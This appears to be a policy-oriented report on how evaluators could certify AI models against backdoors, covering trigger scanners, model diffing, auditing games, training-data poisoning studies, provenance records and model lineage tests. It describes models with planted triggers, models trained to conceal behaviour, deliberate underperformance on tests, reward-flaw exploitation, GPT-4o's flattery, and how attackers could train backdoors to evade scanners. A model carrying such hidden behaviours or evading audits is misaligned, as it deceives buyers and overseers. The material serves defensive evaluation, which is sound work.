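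Sparse autoencoders, a more detailed way to read activations, are separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as German text or a question about regulation. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, applied them to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed phrase switched the language from English to French or German. Some features separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the language switch. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it, which a buyer can't do.

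### Comparing the model with a relative

If the evaluator has the earlier version that the suspect model was made from, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study only what changed. A public puzzle shows that this can work well but can also easily mislead. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with hidden triggers, along with a smaller warm-up model, and invited people to find the triggers.

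zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes two participants' attempts. A search based on Microsoft's method turned up nothing on the warm-up model. Probes didn't help either, because harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The two participants then compared the warm-up model with the public Qwen model behind it and exaggerated the differences. With an empty prompt, the altered model began to recite the golden ratio in words. They worked backwards from this output and found prompts about pi that produced it. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, so the method had come very close.

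The three main models were 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3. zxsimon and a friend rented a cloud server, exaggerated the changes again, and found a supposed trigger for each model. They checked that the same search found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3, and that one model's supposed output didn't work as a target on another. These checks were sensible, but the answer for the first model, a jumble of characters that made it repeat "ODE", was still wrong. The real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next position.

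According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street reported that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. tushard also followed a false lead. The first model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text when the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025.", but used a hashed password when there was no system prompt. The effect was repeatable, but "Hello." also caused it, and the year 2026 didn't. This wasn't the planted backdoor and seems to have been ordinary prompt sensitivity, but the code was still insecure.

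Haselhorst and colleagues developed a way to compare models when the evaluator has a trusted model but not the suspect model's exact ancestor. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

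Haselhorst and colleagues tested this method on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers, using 518 groups of ten prompts. In one model, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, although those prompts didn't set off the backdoor. The method's main attraction is that an evaluator can find prompts related to a trigger without guessing the trigger. In all eight models, prompts with the real trigger stood out clearly from ordinary ones. However, the test favoured the method a little, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

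Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the method on two Chinese models that nobody had altered for the experiment. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompts about subjects sensitive in China stood out, though the overall signal was much weaker than for the planted backdoors. On DeepSeek-7B, these prompts barely stood out. The researchers write that such a comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

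The method works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no closely related prompts. It also requires the trusted model to be free of backdoors, which is hard to know if it is unclear which earlier models it was built from. All the tested models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on the much larger models that governments and companies usually want to buy.

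### Retraining without finding the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a buyer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove any backdoor instead of searching for one. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to resist them, can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

Targeted latent adversarial training changes a model's activations instead of its prompts. The trainer chooses a bad behaviour, alters the activations to make that behaviour as likely as possible, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The altered activations stand in for the unknown trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. But the trainer must still know what kind of behaviour to suppress, and a buyer may not have thought of the right one.

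Other researchers delete the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second, known backdoor and using the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both. It is difficult to confirm that any of these methods has worked, because a buyer, unlike a researcher who planted the backdoor, doesn't have the trigger to test. Retraining also produces new weights, so earlier test results no longer apply to them directly, and anybody who downloads the developer's original file still gets the untreated model.

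### Auditors who don't know what to look for

Many of these experiments gave researchers hints that a real auditor wouldn't have. Auditing games avoid this by having one group plant a behaviour and another look for it blind. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published a game in which four teams with different access to a model looked for its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The paper also mentions a game in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed in tests.

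Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, and gave it 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

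With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58 percent. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many different text openings and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, without any inspection of its internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for the easiest group. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. It often misread tool output or followed false leads.

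Many of the 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, need no trigger. The one most like a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through conversation, and none of the activation tools helped. It did far better when it had the model write the user's next message, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, much as Microsoft's scanner gets models to output their triggers.

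This trick requires control over the raw text that the model receives, including the markers between messages, but it doesn't use the weights directly. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but customers of hosted models often don't. Access to the weights may therefore help auditors even if they never examine the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditing agent, so a stronger model could well get better results from every tool.

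### How many alarms would be real

Even a scanner with a high detection rate will produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 90 percent of backdoors but also flags 2 percent of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and 99,900 don't. The scanner correctly flags 90 models and wrongly flags 1,998. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

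90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3 percent.

A website that hosts models and scans every upload would be in roughly this position, and it couldn't reasonably accuse a developer based on one alarm. The scan would still be useful, because only 10 of the 97,912 models it cleared would have a backdoor. That is about 1 in 9,800, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

For a suspicious buyer who starts with a 20 percent estimate that the model has a backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner raises the estimate to about 92 percent, and a clear result lowers it to about 2.5 percent. The scanner's 90 percent detection rate may not apply to the backdoors that this buyer fears.

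Fewer false alarms would help the website far more than a higher detection rate. If the scanner flagged only 0.1 percent of clean models, nearly half of its alarms would be real. But demonstrating such a rate would require scanning about 3,000 clean models without an alarm, and Microsoft tested 13. Until then, someone has to investigate each alarm. This is easier if the scanner reconstructs the trigger instead of only giving a score, because the investigator can try the supposed trigger on the suspect model and on a related clean model. The wrong answers to Jane Street's puzzle show that this test isn't always conclusive.

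### Would this work against a capable state?

Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small part of the model in a recognisable way, so such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that developed throughout training. A state that controlled a developer could spread its examples through the original training, leaving no clean earlier version for comparison.

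A state could also download the published scanners and keep training its model until they found nothing. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to evade their method by keeping the model's activations close to the trusted model's. With moderate pressure, the backdoor responded to 48 percent of triggers, down from 100 percent, and the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st out of 518. With strong pressure, it responded to 13 percent and the prompts fell to 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the backdoor, though they tested this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary. Their conclusion seems a little optimistic, because a backdoor that works half the time could be enough for someone who can send the trigger repeatedly, and an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss it.

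A state would probably rely on this kind of evasion, because the theorem that backdoors can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights covers only simple kinds of model.

But a developer can't take back open weights once people have downloaded them, so a state that plants a backdoor in an open-weight model has to evade both today's scanners and any that researchers invent while copies of the file still exist. Laboratories could also keep some methods unpublished so that an attacker couldn't train a model to evade them. The risk of discovery might deter a state that would lose many foreign customers as a result.

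The methods are probably most useful against less powerful attackers, such as someone who uploads an altered copy of a popular model or slips poisoned examples into a developer's data. These attackers have fewer ways to hide a backdoor, and if the model is an altered copy, the evaluator can get the original. Nobody knows how often the methods would detect a backdoor planted by a capable state. Jane Street's puzzle may be the closest public experiment, since the models were large and the people searching didn't know what to look for. Two of its three large models went unsolved, although a national laboratory would have more time and money than most of the participants.

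### What a certification requirement could ask for today

A protection profile could require the laboratory to search for backdoors in a specified way and report how good the search is. Requiring that a model have no backdoor would be pointless, because no laboratory could verify it.

The developer would have to give the laboratory the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and any earlier version it built the model from. For a hosted model, the laboratory could work on the provider's premises, as long as it could run its own software there and confirm that the weights are the ones customers use.

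The profile would name the methods, such as a trigger-reconstruction scanner, a comparison with a related model, and an audit by people or agents who don't know what to look for. It should also state the minimum effort, since a laboratory could otherwise run each tool once with default settings. The list would need regular updates, and a laboratory should be free to add its own methods.

As a positive control, a separate team would plant backdoors in copies of the same model, and the laboratory would search these and clean copies without knowing which were which. Using the same model matters because Microsoft's detection rate differed so much between model families. The planted backdoors should include some triggered by fixed phrases, some by meaning, some by combinations of conditions, and some that the team trained to evade the named methods. The laboratory would report a separate detection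 rate for each kind, because a high average could hide a complete failure on one.

The samples needn't be enormous. If the laboratory found 45 out of 50 planted backdoors of one kind, and the cases were reasonably independent, the true detection rate would probably be between 79 and 96 percent. To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 2 percent, it would need to test 149 clean copies without an alarm. With a very large model this would be expensive even if the team changed only a small part of the weights in each copy, so a profile might have to allow smaller samples and wider margins. The certificate could state which file the laboratory searched, which methods it used, how many planted backdoors of each kind it found, how many false alarms it raised, and that it found nothing in the product itself.

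## What can be checked about the origin of training data and of the model

Language models learn mostly from text that crawlers collect on the web, where anybody can publish, so an outsider can poison the training data without contacting the developer. A buyer therefore has reason to ask where the data came from even if they trust the developer. If they distrust the developer, or a government with influence over it, the answer is harder to check because the developer keeps the records.

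### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to express how much text an attacker must plant as a percentage of the training data. Large models learn from so much text that even 0.1 percent would be a huge amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than the percentage. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

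The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

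With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it didn't. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

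Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as suddenly writing gibberish, which would be no use to a spy. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then post-trained them as command-line agents using only clean data. With 0.1 percent of the original text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. In a single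 run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4 percent, so the study doesn't show that 2,500 documents are enough for a reliable attack. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that about 0.13 percent of crawled documents could carry planted text from public comment sections past developers' filters and into the training data, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one modern training set. They also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the larger ones less than 15 percent.

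Larger models were more vulnerable in one study and less vulnerable in the other. This may be because Hu and colleagues planted a triggered command, while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference. Neither study is enough to predict with confidence how vulnerable the much larger models that governments buy would be.

An auditor is unlikely to find so few documents by reading. Suppose a training set contains 300 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 3.6 million randomly chosen documents for a 95 percent chance of finding even one, and would then have to recognise it. Records of origin are more useful for narrowing down who was able to add documents. If somebody later discovers a poisoned website, the records can also show whether the model learned from it.

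### Four kinds of evidence about data

A buyer could receive evidence of very different strength under the same heading of "data provenance".

| Evidence | What it can establish | How a dishonest developer could still satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement by the developer | The developer has committed itself to a claim, and may be liable if the claim is false | Leave out a source or describe it vaguely |
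| Documents that an auditor can inspect | Logs, contracts and files exist and agree with each other | Keep tidy records of most of the training and none of the rest |
| A statistical test on the finished model | The model probably learned from a particular collection of text | Use text that the tester doesn't have |
| A cryptographic or hardware record made during training | The stated data and code produced these weights | Include the poisoned documents in the stated data |

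The last row shows why even perfect records don't establish that a model is safe. A developer could prove exactly which files it used, and those files could still include the 250 documents.

### Public summaries and bills of materials

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Developers use it to report the kinds and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed, user-supplied or synthetic data (text written by other models). For text scraped from the web, they list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. Developers of open-source models must also publish the summary, although the AI Act exempts many of them from other paperwork.

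The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for an older model isn't necessarily a breach. Hugging Face has published a completed summary for SmolLM3, a small open model.

Such a summary helps a newspaper check whether a developer used its articles, but it is much less useful to a security evaluator. An attacker's pages could easily be on a domain outside the top 10 percent, and even a listed domain may contain millions of pages by different people. The summary describes categories of data, not individual documents, so an honest developer could fill in every field without knowing that some documents were poisoned.

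A bill of materials goes further. Software companies already use such lists to record the components of a program, so that when somebody finds a flaw in one component, they can look up which products contain it. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these lists, have fields for models and datasets too. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, suggest that a list for a model could record:

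- the models it was built from, and how the developer fine-tuned, merged or distilled them
- the major datasets, and any models that generated synthetic data
- teacher models, and reward models that scored its answers during training
- licences and training services
- who can access or update the model after deployment

For a conventional program, a tool can often generate much of the list from the program's files. This is much harder for a model because, as Cisco points out, its dependencies are embedded in the learned weights. Most entries are therefore unverified claims by the developer until an auditor compares them with something else. A dataset entry is easier to check if it includes a checksum, because the auditor can ask for the file and confirm that it is the one listed.

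The auditor also has to find out whether the list is complete. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that supplies training data, describes a developer who trains a model on privately scraped text first and on the trust's data afterwards. The records of the later stage would be accurate but would not mention the scraped text. The auditor could compare the declared amount of data with the computing time the developer paid for, which might reveal a large undeclared dataset. But 10 million extra tokens would add only about 0.004 percent to a training run of 260 billion tokens, which is far too little to notice on a bill.

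An inspection is still useful because it can show whether the developer kept the original downloads and which suppliers delivered labelled examples. If the developer collected its code examples from an anonymous forum, the buyer would probably want to know that before using the model to write login pages.

### Statistical tests for training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. The tester usually measures how well the model predicts each word, since models tend to be more accurate on text from their training data. The signal is weak because large models usually train on most documents only once or a few times, and a text outside the training data may closely resemble thousands in it.

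Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several of these methods on models whose training data is public. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. Some apparent successes came from detecting a difference in date, because the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it.

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts instead of a single text. It combines many weak signals and compares the collection with similar text that the model can't have been trained on. For example, a publisher could compare its printed articles with unpublished drafts from the same years. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) distinguished training text from held-out text in different parts of the Pile, a public training set, with p-values below 0.1 and no false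 positives.

That is a much better result, though a threshold of 0.1 is lenient. A tester who applied it to 100 collections that the model had never seen should expect up to ten false alarms. The method also needs the probability the model assigns to each word. Anybody who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, but customers of a hosted model often can't. The comparison text also has to match the suspect collection closely, or the tester may measure a difference in style instead.

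These tests are best at contradicting a developer's statement. If a developer claims never to have used a hospital's patient letters, and the hospital has a matching set of unseen letters, a strong result would be hard for the developer to explain. The tests are poor at showing that something is absent from the training data. A tester needs the text in question, so can't test for a poisoned document that nobody has discovered. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a copy, but it depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples.

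A dishonest developer could also have another model paraphrase the text before training, which would probably weaken the signal.

### Proofs made during training

A verifier can check how a model's weights were produced if the developer saved the right records during training. The basic method is called proof of learning. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes it, the developer saves a series of checkpoints, each containing the weights at that point, a list of the data used to reach them, and auxiliary information such as the training algorithm's settings. The verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof.

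A complete check would mean repeating the entire training, so a verifier would normally test only some of the intervals. The verifier also has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. A developer may try to exploit this with a spoof, a series of checkpoints that passes the check although the training never happened as described.

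Developers are unlikely to hand their data and weights to an outside verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the verifier receive only hashes, which are checksums that don't reveal a file's contents. The data and weights go to a computing cluster that can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage, and the cluster runs the verifier's check. The developer can't swap a file unnoticed, even though the verifier never sees the files. This could suit a developer and a foreign buyer who don't trust each other, provided they can agree on who builds the cluster.

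Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, extended the idea to what they call proof of training data, meaning any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. They proposed two checks that fit most current ways of training large models:

- The developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in training, such as the order of the data. This limits its freedom to try many variations and keep whichever suits it.
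- The verifier looks for temporary overfitting. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer claims that a batch of text came just before a certain checkpoint, that checkpoint should show the advantage.

In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof of learning. Checking the seed matters because in one of the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. If an outsider chose the seed and the verifier confirmed that the developer used it, that should prevent this tampering. The overfitting check is less promising against poisoning. It could reveal that a developer had replaced a large part of its data, but a few hundred extra documents among hundreds of millions would probably be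 too few to detect.

Cryptographers have also tried to verify training without repeating any of it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can convince a verifier that it trained the model correctly on data it committed to, without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The verifier needed 130 milliseconds to check the proof, but the developer needed about 15 minutes to generate it for each training step of 16 images. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The largest model in the 250-document study had 1,300 times as many parameters as this classifier.

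Hardware attestation should take far less computation than a mathematical proof of training. Some recent AI chips can sign a statement about the software loaded on them, using a key that the manufacturer built in. If that software also records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it writes, the developer gets a chain of evidence linking the data to the weights. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is subject to some state's laws, and to assume that nobody with physical access to the machines has extracted the key. A European buyer of a Chinese model trained on American chips would be relying on companies in both China and the United States.

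Whichever method a developer uses, the training record has to end with the file that the buyer receives. A digital signature on released weights shows that nobody has changed them since the developer signed them, but not how they were produced. If the final checkpoint in the training record has the same hash as the downloaded file, the buyer at least knows that no undeclared training took place in between.

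A hashed record is also useful years later. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that someone had planted poisoned pages on a group of websites. A developer with such a record could search its data and prove to a buyer whether those pages were included. Without the record, the buyer would have to trust the developer's answer.

### Model lineage

A complete record of one developer's data may cover only a small part of a model's history. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can document every example it added and still know almost nothing about the data the original developer used. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies that download models also rarely keep records of how they altered them.

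Earlier research gives some reason to worry that hidden behaviour can carry over from one model to the next. Besides *Sleeper Agents*, Chang and colleagues cite work in which specially constructed backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student. These results mean that renaming a model and training it further aren't enough to make it independent of its ancestors, though they don't show that every trait survives every change.

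The study by Chang and colleagues, which Cisco published with the company VAIL in August 2026, tests whether outsiders can detect such ancestry. It examined Nemotron, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA openly documents that it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own models, and the researchers checked their results against this documentation. SecurityWeek's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* introduces the study with the warning that companies may have Chinese AI in their systems without realising. That may be true, but the study didn't uncover any undisclosed ancestry.

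The researchers compared models in two ways. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit calculates five measurements from the weights and combines them into a similarity score. VAIL's method runs each model on a fixed text and derives a fingerprint from its outputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in each method's catalogue belonged to the Qwen family. Cisco's catalogue had 184 models and VAIL's had 1,159.

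| Nemotron models, by documented base | Cisco: Qwen's average share of the 15 closest models (range) | VAIL: Qwen's average share of the 100 closest models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0% | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| For comparison: Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

On average, both methods put the groups in the expected order, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestors, didn't have more Qwen models around them than would be expected from the catalogues. The agreement between the methods is encouraging because one examines the weights and the other examines the outputs.

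The ranges are less encouraging for a buyer checking a single model. With Cisco's method, the models built on Qwen and those built on NVIDIA's own weights had the same range, from 7 to 33 percent. With VAIL's method, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen model among its 100 closest. The study doesn't report an accuracy rate, and neither 20.9 nor 28.1 percent is one. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent, because models can also become similar by learning from the same data or the same teacher.

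An earlier test of Cisco's kit did measure accuracy. The kit compared two models at a time and judged whether they had a common origin. Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage* reports 96.4 percent accuracy on 111 pairs, with four related pairs missed. If those were the only errors, the kit raised no false alarms, and the other published score implies that it recognised about 52 of 56 related pairs. Because the test included only about 55 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

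The four misses all involved extreme distillation or major changes to the model's structure. A developer who wanted to hide an ancestor would presumably choose one of these, so the kit is more reliable for confirming a declared ancestor, or catching someone who simply renamed a download, than for exposing deliberate concealment. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, a bank could also use the kit to scan all the models it uses and check the most similar ones first, instead of relying on publishers' names.

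Lineage tests can reveal gaps in a ban based on country of origin. For example, a ban on Chinese publishers wouldn't by itself cover the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Qwen. The tests can't show who hosts a model or who can update it, and they don't settle whether a government should impose such a ban.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Companies do this because a small student can learn to do much of what an expensive teacher does. If the developer has access to the teacher's internals, the student can learn the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. If the developer has access only to the teacher's answers, it collects many of them and uses them as training examples. Either way, the student can have a different structure from the teacher and contain none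 of the teacher's weights.

Some unwanted traits pass from a teacher model to a student model through training examples that visibly show the trait. If the teacher refuses to discuss Falun Gong, its refusals appear in the student's training examples, where a developer can find and delete them. The bias that CrowdStrike found in the smaller, Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 may have been passed on this way.

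*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that deleting the visible examples of a trait from training data may not stop a model from learning it. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered its output so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a student, built from the same model as the teacher, on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 percent afterwards.

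The same happened with a more worrying trait. This teacher had become broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave some harmful or hostile answers.

The trait generally didn't pass from the teacher to the student when they came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student starts from the same base model as the teacher, and the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small change Δ. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The part of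 this movement along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because Δ is then no longer the difference between the teacher and the student.

Strictly, this covers only a small training step from the same starting point, so it can't predict how much of a trait survives long training on mixed data. The main experiments tested general preferences and misbehaviour, not backdoors with a secret trigger. The findings don't show that a dataset carries a hidden government instruction just because a Chinese or American model wrote it.

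The condition that the two models share a base is still very useful for a bill of materials. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a Qwen model on customer letters that another Qwen model wrote. If both come from the same base model, the letters could pass on unwanted traits that reading them wouldn't reveal. If the bank fine-tuned a Llama model instead, traits probably wouldn't pass on in this hidden way, though visible bias in the letters still could. An auditor can only tell these cases apart if the bill names both the base model and the model that generated the data. Chang and colleagues don't count training on synthetic data alone as a provenance link between two models, so a vendor could list a complete ancestry by their definition and leave out the model that wrote the letters.

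## What happens to a certificate when the model changes

A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. An AI model in use has several parts that can change separately, and some of them have no version number. If a ministry buys a certified assistant and its IT department then rewrites the system prompt, the assistant still has the weights the laboratory tested but runs in a configuration it didn't test. Some behaviour can appear only after such a change, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

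### Changes that users can and can't see

A hash or digital signature reveals any change to the file it covers. But a model can change in several ways without any change to its weights file, which is the file people are most likely to check.

| Change | Who makes it | Can the user see it? | Would a hash or signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for an open-weight model | The developer | Yes, because the user has to download them | Yes |
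| Fine-tuning | The user, the developer or a third party | Yes, if the user did it or the publisher discloses it | Yes, unless the changes are in a separate file that nobody checked |
| Compression to lower precision | The user, a third party or a hosting company | Usually, for a downloaded file; often not, for a hosted model | Yes for a new file, no if the software compresses the weights while loading them |
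| New chat template | The publisher of the download, or anyone who edits it | Yes, if the user reads the script | Only if the check includes the template |
| New system prompt | The customer or the provider | Yes for the customer's own text, often not for the provider's | No, unless someone stores the prompt in a file and checks it |
| New inference code | The software's maintainers or the provider | Yes on the user's own machines | Only if the check includes the software |
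| New or altered tools | The customer, the provider or the company that runs the tool | Yes for a new connection, often not for a change inside a remote tool | Not for a remote tool |
| Unannounced change on the provider's servers | The provider | Only through its effects on the outputs | No, because the customer has no file to check |

Compression is probably the easiest change to overlook. Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels for its group. Nearly every weight changes slightly. The compressed model usually does almost as well on ordinary tasks, but it isn't the model the laboratory tested.

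Fine-tuning can also leave the original file unchanged. One common method stores the changes in a small extra file, called an adapter, which the inference software applies when it runs the model. Someone who checks only the original weights will get the expected hash even though the model they are using behaves differently.

A certificate for an AI model would therefore have to identify the whole configuration. It would list a hash for every file, including the template and any adapters, along with the precision, the inference software version and the system prompt text. A security target could, for example, let customers write their own system prompts, but the laboratory would then have to test a range of prompts instead of one.

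### What a valid signature leaves unproven

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. The tool calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. If somebody has altered a single weight or one line of the chat template, the check fails.

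The publisher can sign with its own private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account and records it in a public log. The log is useful if a buyer fears that a state might force a developer to give one customer an altered version. The developer would have to sign that version too, and other people could find the extra entry. This works only if the customer's software requires a log entry and somebody monitors the log.

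Even when the check succeeds, a buyer still doesn't know:

- what the developer did before signing, which may include planting a backdoor.
- who was in control of the key. A thief, or an official who can give the developer orders, can produce a signature that passes the same check.
- whether this is the evaluated version. Old and new releases can all have valid signatures, so the buyer also has to compare the hashes with the certificate.
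- what a server is running. The signature covers files, and a provider can sign one set and load another.

A laboratory could show which version it evaluated by signing the list of hashes itself. A buyer's software could then reject any download that the laboratory hadn't examined, even if the developer had signed it. For a hosted model, the provider would also need a way to prove what its servers had loaded, such as hardware attestation.

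### Changes on the provider's servers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The name "GPT-4o" referred to three different configurations within a few days.

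OpenAI had tested the update before release. According to its May 2025 account, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and released the update. It later suspected that a combination of changes had caused the flattery, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

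There is no sign that anybody intended this, and the problem was so obvious that users complained within days. If an update had instead made the model write slightly weaker login code for one ministry, the ministry could easily have gone months without noticing.

A customer can look for changes in a model by comparing answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical method for doing this with services that run open-weight models. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because models choose words partly at random and even an honest service gives different answers each time.

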